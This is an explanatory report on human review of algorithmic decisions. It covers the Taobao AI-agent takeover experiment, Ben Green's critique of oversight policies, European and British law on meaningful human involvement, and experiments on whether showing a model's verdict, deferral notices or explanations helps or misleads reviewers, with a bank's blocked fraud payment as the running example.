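Privacy International (2025) quotes the Home Office's defence in a complaint to the ICO. The department says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one does not trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. That second step is a useful safeguard only if staff think again when they take it, rather than just retyping the recommendation. The department may also have a good reason for asking staff to explain rejections, since the explanations could reveal faults in its rules. But wrong acceptances reveal faults too, and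 the department could look for those by asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases.

The documents show that the rule exists but do not show how strongly it affects decisions. The Home Office could measure this by dropping the rule for some teams, or extending it to acceptances, and comparing how often staff reject recommendations.

A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, made recommendations for reviews of whether a person on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS tag. It also filled in part of the form caseworkers used to record the outcome. This saves typing, but if the entries match the tool's recommendation, a caseworker who disagrees has to rewrite them. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool improved efficiency. Privacy International disputes that it stopped then, citing a letter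 from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation in an individual case.

### Minutes per case

Time is easier to measure than authority, but giving staff more of it is expensive. With five fraud analysts and six minutes per alert, as in *PixSim*, a bank could handle 400 alerts in an eight-hour day without breaks. Doubling the time to twelve minutes would cut this to 200, and the bank would then have to hire five more analysts, flag fewer payments or let half the alerts lapse. The last two options would let more suspicious payments through without review.

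A bank can average six minutes per alert without giving every alert the same time. If four alerts in five take four minutes each, the fifth can take fourteen. That would probably be enough to read the record for the blocked transfer, phone the customer and go through the scam questions. A strict six-minute limit on each case would rule out the phone call, so the bank could instead set a target for the whole shift and let staff decide which cases need longer, at no extra cost.

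In a study of Taobao's AI agent by Wang and colleagues, workers actively spent an average of 248 seconds on a chat, while the chat itself lasted 462 seconds. They typically had about three chats open at once. The study also offers some evidence on what happens when the agent takes over some of their work.

### The Taobao experiment

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent on standard enquiries and handle all other chats themselves, and 345 to handle every chat without the agent. The experiment ran for 17 days in August 2024. The study covers 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8 per cent were standard enquiries that the agent could take on.

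Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed from the first two weeks of August, before the experiment began. For standard enquiries, chats became about 15 per cent shorter in the group with the agent, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. In their main analysis, they found no significant change in the share of customers who came back about the same issue, but when they used hourly instead of daily data, they found a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

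These averages hide large differences between chats that ended in different ways. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. Wang and colleagues report the changes in duration as coefficients on a logarithmic scale, such as 19.1 and 40.8 per cent for the two kinds of automatic escalation. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.

| What happened | Duration | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
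|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry was beyond the agent, worker took over | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm detected frustration, worker took over | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

When the enquiry was beyond the agent's ability, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in ratings ran from about −0.18 to +0.17, so any drop was probably small. When the customer was frustrated, ratings fell about as much after a takeover as when the agent finished alone, so at least some customers seem to have disliked dealing with the agent whether or not a person joined later.

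The experiment did not vary workers' authority, the time they had for each case or the information they received about what the agent had done. The results therefore cannot show whether reasons, a better record or more authority would have helped the frustrated customers. Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, but not which chats they took over or why, so the comparison between kinds of escalation depends on how well the researchers matched the chats.

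They do suggest that authority alone is not enough. A worker who took over a chat was fully responsible for finishing it, within standard procedures that set out responses and recommended actions. This was true whether or not the customer was frustrated.

Wang and colleagues think workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers because they saw little chance of rescuing them. Co-author Lauren Lu makes the same argument in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, and calls the workers' response learned helplessness, which means giving up because past effort seemed to make no difference. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over a frustrated customer's chat from the AI agent, against 10.0 when the enquiry was beyond the agent. A language model rated 44 per cent of workers' contributions as proactive in the frustrated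 customers' chats and 58 per cent in the others, with no difference in empathy.

The drop in effort is real but modest, and nobody asked the workers why it happened. Timing may also partly explain one of the larger differences. Workers accounted for 43 per cent of the exchanges in frustrated chats and 65 per cent in the others, but frustration escalations usually came late, after the agent had already handled much of the conversation. The number of exchanges after the takeover was similar, at 5.1 in frustrated chats and 5.5 in the others.

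Pay may have mattered too. Workers earned a fixed amount per chat, plus a possible quality bonus for non-standard enquiries. Wang and colleagues mention no bonus for the standard enquiries that the agent could handle, so workers may have had little financial reason to spend longer on a difficult takeover. The pay rules were the same for all three kinds of takeover, but a missing bonus would probably do the most harm in the chats that needed the most effort. A bank that pays or ranks staff by cases closed could create the same problem.

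Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long study by Zhang and Narayandas of 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations, in which software suggested replies to the staff. The suggestions made customers who wanted to cancel a subscription noticeably more positive, but did little for customers with repeat complaints about persistent faults, such as delivery problems, because better wording couldn't fix the delivery. Giving those staff the power to fix the fault, or access to a colleague who could, seems the obvious remedy, though the study did not test it.

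The clearest sign that a lighter workload helps comes from the Taobao chats that the agent took no part in. Customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher when the worker had the agent to handle standard enquiries. The workers also switched away from each chat slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away from it. These gains are small, but the agent had taken over only a small part of their work.

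Wang and colleagues consider giving takeovers to specialists, who might notice frustration sooner. But specialists would deal with angry customers all day and might lose touch with ordinary enquiries. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who handles takeovers. Taking over earlier may be the cheaper improvement. When workers stepped in unprompted, usually before the customer's mood had worsened much, ratings fell less and fewer customers seem to have come back. These chats may have been easier to rescue, though, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

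### Green's argument against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that governments rely too much on human reviewers in the first place. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His argument runs as follows:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
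2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use, and let agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

Lack of time is part of the problem with algorithm oversight. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, as the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports. But he also said people may simply be bad at some of the judgments, such as whether to ban a Gmail account.

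Green's argument therefore both supports and challenges the fourth view. Staff with authority can reverse right decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right. If staff correct 10 of the 20 mistakes but also reverse 12 of the right decisions, 78 cases end up right, two fewer than with the system alone. More authority would help only if staff became better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, and for that they need information and time.

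He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under such a rule, DWP would have to show that the caseworkers it calls the "ultimate safeguard" for benefit advances correct enough of the model's mistakes.

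Defenders of human review can reply that much of its poor record comes from the conditions in which people do it. How a reviewer performs with two minutes, a bare score and a form to fill in for every disagreement is weak evidence of what a well-supported reviewer could do. Green's proposal would let an agency run a trial under better conditions, but the agency would have to show from the results that those conditions worked.

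The Taobao results give defenders some support, since people did compensate when the agent couldn't handle an enquiry. But in those chats, the monitoring algorithm had already spotted the problem, and the worker only had to solve it. Overseeing a benefits model is harder, because a wrong flag looks the same as a right one until somebody investigates.

Imperfect review can still help the people whose cases it corrects. DWP's staff approved many advances for older applicants whom the model had flagged too often, and those people would have been worse off if the flag had decided their cases. Green could accept this and still object to the department using the review to defend the model's selection, which left the same people waiting.

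Public review also has weaknesses. Amsterdam's advisory council on welfare could object to the city's model but had no power to stop the pilot, much like a bank worker who can see that a block is wrong but lacks the authority to lift it. Green's version would avoid this by requiring approval before a system is used. But a vote held before launch could not decide what to do about an individual customer's transfer. Someone would still have to take over that case, so his proposal can supplement the reviewer's work but not replace it.

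Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further than Green. It counts human review among the inadequate safeguards against discrimination and calls on states to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. A ban would end escalations from such systems. Agencies would still have to choose whom to investigate, whether by rules, by chance or on an official's hunch, and officials acting on hunches can also discriminate.

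### What the law requires

European and British law impose three kinds of duty: to give the reviewer power, to give the reviewer information, and to inform the person affected by the decision. An organisation can fulfil one kind and neglect the others.

| Rule | Reviewer's power | Reviewer's information | Information for the affected person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person must be able to intervene | No specific duty | Meaningful information about the logic involved | May 2018 |
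| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human involvement must be meaningful, and a person must be able to intervene | No specific duty | Information about the decision | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output | Ability to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | None | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | Training | Notice that the organisation is using the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
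| EU AI Act, Article 86 | None | None | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 on paper, but see below |

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, but where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 say that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. After the *Schufa* judgment, a score can count as the decision if the organisation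 receiving it relies heavily on it, so an override that staff hardly ever use offers little legal protection.

The UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version. Organisations may now let machines make most significant decisions alone, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". One factor to consider is how far the decision came from profiling, but the Act doesn't define the phrase by how long a reviewer spends on a case or whether they can override the machine.

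The Home Office's IPIC tool shows why such a definition matters. In a November 2024 freedom of information ruling on what the department had to disclose, the ICO said that IPIC only recommends which cases to prioritise and is not an automated decision-making tool. Privacy International objects that the ICO did not examine how thorough the human review was. The ICO treated the data protection arguments as a separate matter, and Privacy International then raised them in its 2025 complaint.

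The EU's AI Act is more explicit about staff authority. For "high-risk" systems, Article 14 requires developers to build in the means for a person to disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, but neither article sets a minimum amount. The articles also don't forbid making staff fill in a form only when they disagree with the system.

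These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as deciding on public benefits or assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a model like the one that blocked the £1,800 would probably fall outside these duties even at a bank in the EU.

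The law is weakest on what information a reviewer must receive. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. This implies a need for good instructions and training, but it does not clearly entitle overseers to the reasons for each decision, and it does not cover promises that a chat agent has made. Article 26 requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, but not to show them to the person who takes over a case. A company could comply and still give its staff only a transcript.

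**Information for the affected person.** The law requires much more here. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned a woman in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

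The ruling does not require the company to give this explanation to its own staff. But customers are likely to ask the staff member who answers the phone, and a company that has to produce the explanation anyway could attach it to the case. British courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Its original start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand, because it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in the Act, and the rules that classify those systems are among those postponed, so people probably won't be able to rely on it before December 2027.

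British customers also gained a right on 19 June 2026 to complain directly to organisations about their use of personal data, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026). A customer with a blocked payment could use it to ask what the bank did with their data. The complaint would reach another member of staff, who would need access to the records and the authority to correct a mistake.

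## Does seeing the system's verdict help or mislead?

The case for blind review depends on people often following a wrong verdict when they see it. Experiments show that they do, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one of the most worrying results, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

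*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found automation bias in its strictest form in only about 7 per cent of cases, and the AI advice improved performance overall. Time pressure seemed to make the consequences of the bias worse. It did not make the bias more frequent, though the study may have had too few instances to detect a change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work.

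These figures alone cannot tell a bank whether to hide its system's verdicts, because right verdicts also help people. Let a be the share of displayed verdicts that are right, g the gain in staff accuracy from seeing a right one, and l the loss from seeing a wrong one. Displaying the verdict then changes accuracy by:

a × g − (1 − a) × l

Showing staff the system's verdict helps only if a is greater than l/(g + l), where a is the share of cases the system got right, g is how much seeing a correct verdict raises staff accuracy, and l is how much seeing a wrong verdict lowers it. The same display could therefore help on one set of cases and do harm on another where the system is right less often, even if the verdicts swayed staff equally on both.

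### Wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues ran an early test of this with the deferral system they had built for camera-trap photographs. They asked 198 people, recruited online, whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs that the model had deferred. Each photograph came with one of four messages, assigned at random.

| Message | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
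| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 57% |
| Both | About 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. The deferral notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on the photographs. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent.

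The predictions did harm partly because people also did worse on the photographs that the model got wrong. When people did not see the prediction, they were right on 50.5 per cent of those photographs, compared with 66.3 per cent of the ones the model got right. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the 80 photographs so that the model was right on half. In 100 such photographs, a person would disagree with the model on about 42 and be right on about 25 of them. Someone who always switched to the model's answer would therefore lose about 25 correct answers and gain about 17.

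People did not often switch their answers to match the model's. Seeing its prediction raised their agreement with it by 8 percentage points on average, and by more when they were unsure of their own answer. A correct prediction shown without the deferral notice raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because people already agreed with most correct predictions. A wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

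With these values for g and l, showing the prediction would help only if it were right more than 63 per cent of the time. In a larger test set, the model was right on 57.7 per cent of all the photographs it deferred. Showing its predictions on those would still have done harm, but the loss would have been less than one point, compared with almost two in the experiment.

Bondi and colleagues warn that their specific results probably won't hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with different expertise. When two wildlife experts took the same test, the deferral notice helped both, but the combined effect of the messages was slightly different than for the volunteers. The volunteers also had much less information than a bank worker, who can look up an account or phone the customer.

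### What a verdict is worth on each route

The model's accuracy was very different on the photographs it did not defer, at 97.8 per cent. Bayes' rule shows how much more a person should learn from a verdict of that kind. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing the verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict "animal" if there is an animal, divided by its probability if there is none. If photographs with and without animals are equally common, and the model errs equally often on both, this ratio is the model's accuracy divided by its error rate. It is then about 44 (0.978/0.022) for the photographs the model kept and about 1.4 (0.577/0.423) for those it deferred.

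Suppose the model's verdict is "animal".

| Person's own estimate that there is an animal | After a verdict as accurate as those on kept photographs | After a verdict as accurate as those on deferred photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 58% |
| 20% | 92% | 25% |

A person who thinks there is probably no animal should change their mind based on the figures in the middle column, but not those in the right-hand one. The calculation still overstates the value of the deferred verdict because it assumes that the person's judgment and the model's are independent. In the experiment, they tended to fail on the same photographs.

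A deferral system handles the photographs in the middle column on its own, so the verdicts that reach people are the least useful ones. This is a good reason to hide them, even without automation bias.

A risk flag can be informative even when it is usually a false alarm. In the simulation by Alves and colleagues, a flag raised the probability of fraud from 1.1 to about 11 per cent, which multiplied the odds by about 11. A worker who dismissed the flag as a likely false alarm would ignore useful information, and one who treated it as proof would be wrong most of the time.

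But staff who know they only receive flagged cases already have most of this information. (The blind review of British benefit advances deliberately removes some of it by mixing in control cases.) The exact score helps only if it distinguishes one flagged case from another. In the blocked transfer, nothing shows whether payments scoring 0.81 are fraudulent more often than those scoring 0.71. The bank could find out from its past alerts and replace the score with a statement such as "about 12 in 100 payments with scores like this were fraud". A worker would be less likely to misread this than a score of 0.81, which could be mistaken for an 81 per cent chance of fraud.

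### When the system is confident and when it is not

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the value of a displayed verdict depends on the model's confidence. They hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference answers.

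The model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participating radiologists, and their estimates moved towards its predictions when they could see them. But seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because gains when the model gave a condition a very low probability were cancelled out by losses when it gave an intermediate one. The clinical history, which the model did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4 per cent closer to the panel's.

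This is the best evidence for treating the escalation routes differently, because a deferral system would hand the uncertain cases to staff. It is indirect, though, since the radiologists saw cases of every kind and nobody told them that the model had deferred.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes with opposite effects. They gave the model's predictions too little weight, but they also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds and sees a shadow that multiplies the odds of a disease by four, giving 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The model also gives 80 per cent, based on the same shadow. The right answer is still 80 per cent, but a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI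 Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise finds that the value of AI assistance depends heavily on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's and whether the person allows for the overlap.

The worker with the blocked transfer could easily make this mistake. If the failed name check helped produce the 0.81 score, a worker who thinks "the name doesn't match, and the score is high too" is counting one fact twice.

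An experiment on fact-checking gives a more favourable result for showing uncertain verdicts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI model's estimate. They measured V(x), the share of answers people got right when the model gave a probability of x that the statement was true. Decisions based on the model's estimate alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than this probability, a designer who cares only about accuracy should let the model decide.

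When the model was confident, people sometimes overruled it because they trusted their own judgment too much. The best policy let the model decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its estimate. Hiding the estimate on the rest worked almost as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. When people had to decide every statement, showing them the estimate was clearly better than hiding it.

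So uncertain estimates were almost useless in this experiment, but they did not do the harm that Bondi and colleagues found. One possible reason is the format. People can see from a displayed probability of 55 per cent that the estimate is weak, whereas "animal present" looks the same whether the model's confidence is high or close to chance. People's estimates also correlated only weakly with the model's (0.13 to 0.20). Participants could look statements up online and saw the right answer after each one, so they had a chance to learn how far to trust the model.

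Better models may make the choice less important in some tasks. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people, though a much smaller share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. A bank can't draw the same conclusion about payments, because the worker may learn something by phone that no model has.

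### Clinicians who learn that the model deferred

Hiding an unreliable verdict should return people to the accuracy they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians treated written cases based on 45 real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Its three common causes each have their own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these causes, so each case called for three decisions.

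Every clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with a model that scored each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were probably wrong. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that the message was not evidence for or against a cause.

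The table covers only the decisions for which the model's score was probably wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient did not have | 28% | 44% | 21% |
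| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the wrong scores prevented the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed treatments, which rose from 31 to 42 per cent, a statistically significant change. The remaining gap in overall treatment accuracy was not statistically significant.

Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had named in advance as their main outcome, recovered almost completely, but the clinicians' errors differed from those made without AI. They missed more conditions (46 against 39 per cent, a difference that could be chance) and diagnosed fewer that weren't there, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The deferral message seems to have made them less likely both to diagnose a condition and to give treatment.

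Some clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the model had found nothing, despite the check at the start. Others may have paid more attention to the causes that still had a score. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used AI at work and by only 2 points among those who had. Practice may help, but the experienced users were also older and more often doctors, and the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

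Jabbour and colleagues tested a better withholding mechanism than any hospital could have, because they used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. Only about one in ten of the 28 hidden scores was right. A system in actual use would have to rely on signs such as its own uncertainty, and would hide many more correct scores. If designers could identify predictions that were wrong nine times in ten, they could reverse them instead of hiding them.

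The comparison with no AI has another weakness. The cases without AI always came first, so the clinicians may have been more tired or more practised by the later ones. The comparison between showing and withholding the scores doesn't have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not. Results were better when the scores were withheld, by 5 percentage points for treatment and 9 for diagnosis, but the paper does not report whether these differences are statistically significant.

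The scores helped when they were right. On the other 107 of the 135 predictions, where the model was mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76 per cent without AI to 81 per cent in the group that saw every score and 83 per cent in the other group. Weighted by size, the two sets of predictions give a rough overall accuracy of 73 per cent with no AI, 75 per cent with every score shown and 77 per cent with the wrong ones withheld. Showing every score was therefore slightly better than having no model, although a hospital that looked only at the wrong scores would conclude that the model did harm.

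For a bank, the equivalent of a missed treatment is a scam payment that staff release. A worker who reads "the model deferred" might relax, as some of the clinicians seem to have done, or concentrate harder, as the volunteers with the photographs did. The wording could affect which of these happens. "The model could not tell whether this is fraud, so check it fully" is harder to misunderstand, although neither study tested such a message.

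### Child-welfare staff who saw wrong scores

Evidence from real work is rarer, because nobody can ethically give staff false scores about children at risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave false scores to staff on a child-welfare hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how those staff decided which calls to investigate.

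From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the tool also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault made the software read some family records as zero, so some scores were wrong, though most were close to correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done in 11,802 cases, including some from before the tool was introduced.

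The tool influenced staff, but they did not always follow it. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of the calls that qualified. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that displayed the label, but only 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake. They therefore overrode mistaken labels at a higher rate, even though each override needed approval.

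Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the calls that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers later offered services in more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low, against 15 per cent of the others in that range.

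When scores were too high, staff showed a similar ability only in the top range. This matters for the blocked transfer because a false fraud alarm is a score that is too high. The 57 per cent is still higher than the 45 per cent of all calls that staff investigated. The mistaken label may have swayed staff, or these families may have been at above-average risk anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught many of the errors because they could still hear the allegations and open the original records, which the fault had not affected. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff, who have always worked with a score, might do worse. Participants in the other experiments usually had less information that could expose a wrong verdict. A bank that shows its workers the score should therefore also let them see the customer's records and the results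 of the checks.

The hotline study may overstate how good the staff's judgment was. Some recalculated scores used information that had changed since the call, such as who was suspected of harming the child. If an investigation uncovered the new information, it could have raised the recalculated score and made the decision to investigate look more perceptive than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have had less effect than the software fault. However, the fault did not occur at random, so they could not rule out other differences between calls with right and wrong scores.

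### An experiment that would settle the question

No study has compared a deferred verdict with a risk flag while keeping the workers and the type of case the same. A bank could do this with past payments for which it now knows whether there was fraud. It would use payments that its real rules had deferred and payments that they had flagged, and randomly assign each to one of four displays:

1. The facts of the case only.
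2. The facts and the reason for the escalation, such as "the model was uncertain" or "the score was above the threshold".
3. The facts, the reason and the verdict.
4. The facts and the reason, with the verdict after the worker has recorded a decision.

Comparing the first two displays would show the effect of the notice itself, which was helpful with the photographs and partly harmful in the hospital cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the method of the fourth display in a military setting. Participants identify aircraft, receive a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and then confirm or revise their answer. The researchers randomly vary whether the recommendation is right and its level of confidence.

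The bank's system should decide what to withhold using only what it knew when the payment came in, rather than the known answers that Jabbour and colleagues used. The bank should count wrongly released and wrongly held payments separately, because overall accuracy can hide a shift from one error to the other. Workers would need their usual records, phone access and time limits, though for old payments a recording or written account would have to replace the phone call.

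Such a test would be large. If about 60 per cent of decisions are right, it would take roughly 4,200 decisions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Four displays on two routes make eight groups, or about 33,600 decisions. Five analysts spending six minutes on each case would need 84 working days. Showing that the effect of a display differs by 3 points between the two routes would take twice as long. The fact-checking study was on a similar scale. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) called for 2,000 people to judge eight statements under each display, but online volunteers cost much less than fraud analysts.

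The harder problem is that a bank often never learns whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent, including those with the highest scores. Hospitals could run the experiment sooner when later tests settle the diagnosis regardless of what the first reader decided.

If seeing the verdict helped on flagged cases but did harm on deferred ones, an organisation could show it only on flagged cases. If it did harm on both, blind review would be the better default where practical. If it helped on both, that would suggest that the harm to the volunteers came from bare labels on difficult photographs, and that staff with good records can safely see the verdict.

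## Do explanations improve the second decision?

Researchers who tested explanations on fraud analysts, content moderators, doctors and volunteers have had mostly disappointing results when the system's verdict was wrong, which is when supporters expect explanations to help most.

The experiments measure how fast people decide, how often they agree with the system and how often they are right. More agreement can easily pass for more accuracy. Suppose each case has two possible answers. Let a be the share of verdicts that are right, r the share of right verdicts that staff accept, and w the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. The share of correct decisions is then:

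a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If an explanation is merely persuasive, it raises the share of right verdicts that staff accept (r) and the share of wrong verdicts they accept (w) by the same amount, d. Their accuracy then changes by (2a − 1) × d, where a is the share of the system's verdicts that are right. Ten points more acceptance adds 8 points of accuracy if the system is right 90 per cent of the time, but none if it is right half the time. An explanation improves people's judgment of the verdicts only if it widens the gap between r and w.

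A study cannot show whether explanations improve the second decision if all the AI's verdicts are correct. Participants in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* saw only correct advice, so trusting it blindly would also have improved their accuracy.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

The experiments closest to the blocked transfer used payments to a large online retailer. Its fraud model approved payments with low scores, declined those with high scores and deferred most of the uncertain ones in between to analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts past payments to judge. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally a list of the six inputs that had contributed most to the score. The attribution methods SHAP,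 LIME and TreeInterpreter produced the lists.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts. This time 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, which was the real rate, compared with half in the first study. The analysts could also now pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two new displays served as placebos. One listed inputs at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

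| Display | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random inputs | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 |
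| Data, score and irrelevant details | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the analysts became less accurate when they saw the score. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The analysts made 200 decisions with the score alone and 300 with SHAP. If those decisions are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for SHAP's gain over the score alone is roughly 0 to 18 percentage points.

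In the second study, which had 500 decisions per display, the gain disappeared. The analysts did about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations. They were also slower with explanations than with the score alone, and the difference was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The 2022 times include a ten-minute allowance for each payment that went to a senior colleague. Without that allowance, a decision took about 38 seconds with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation.

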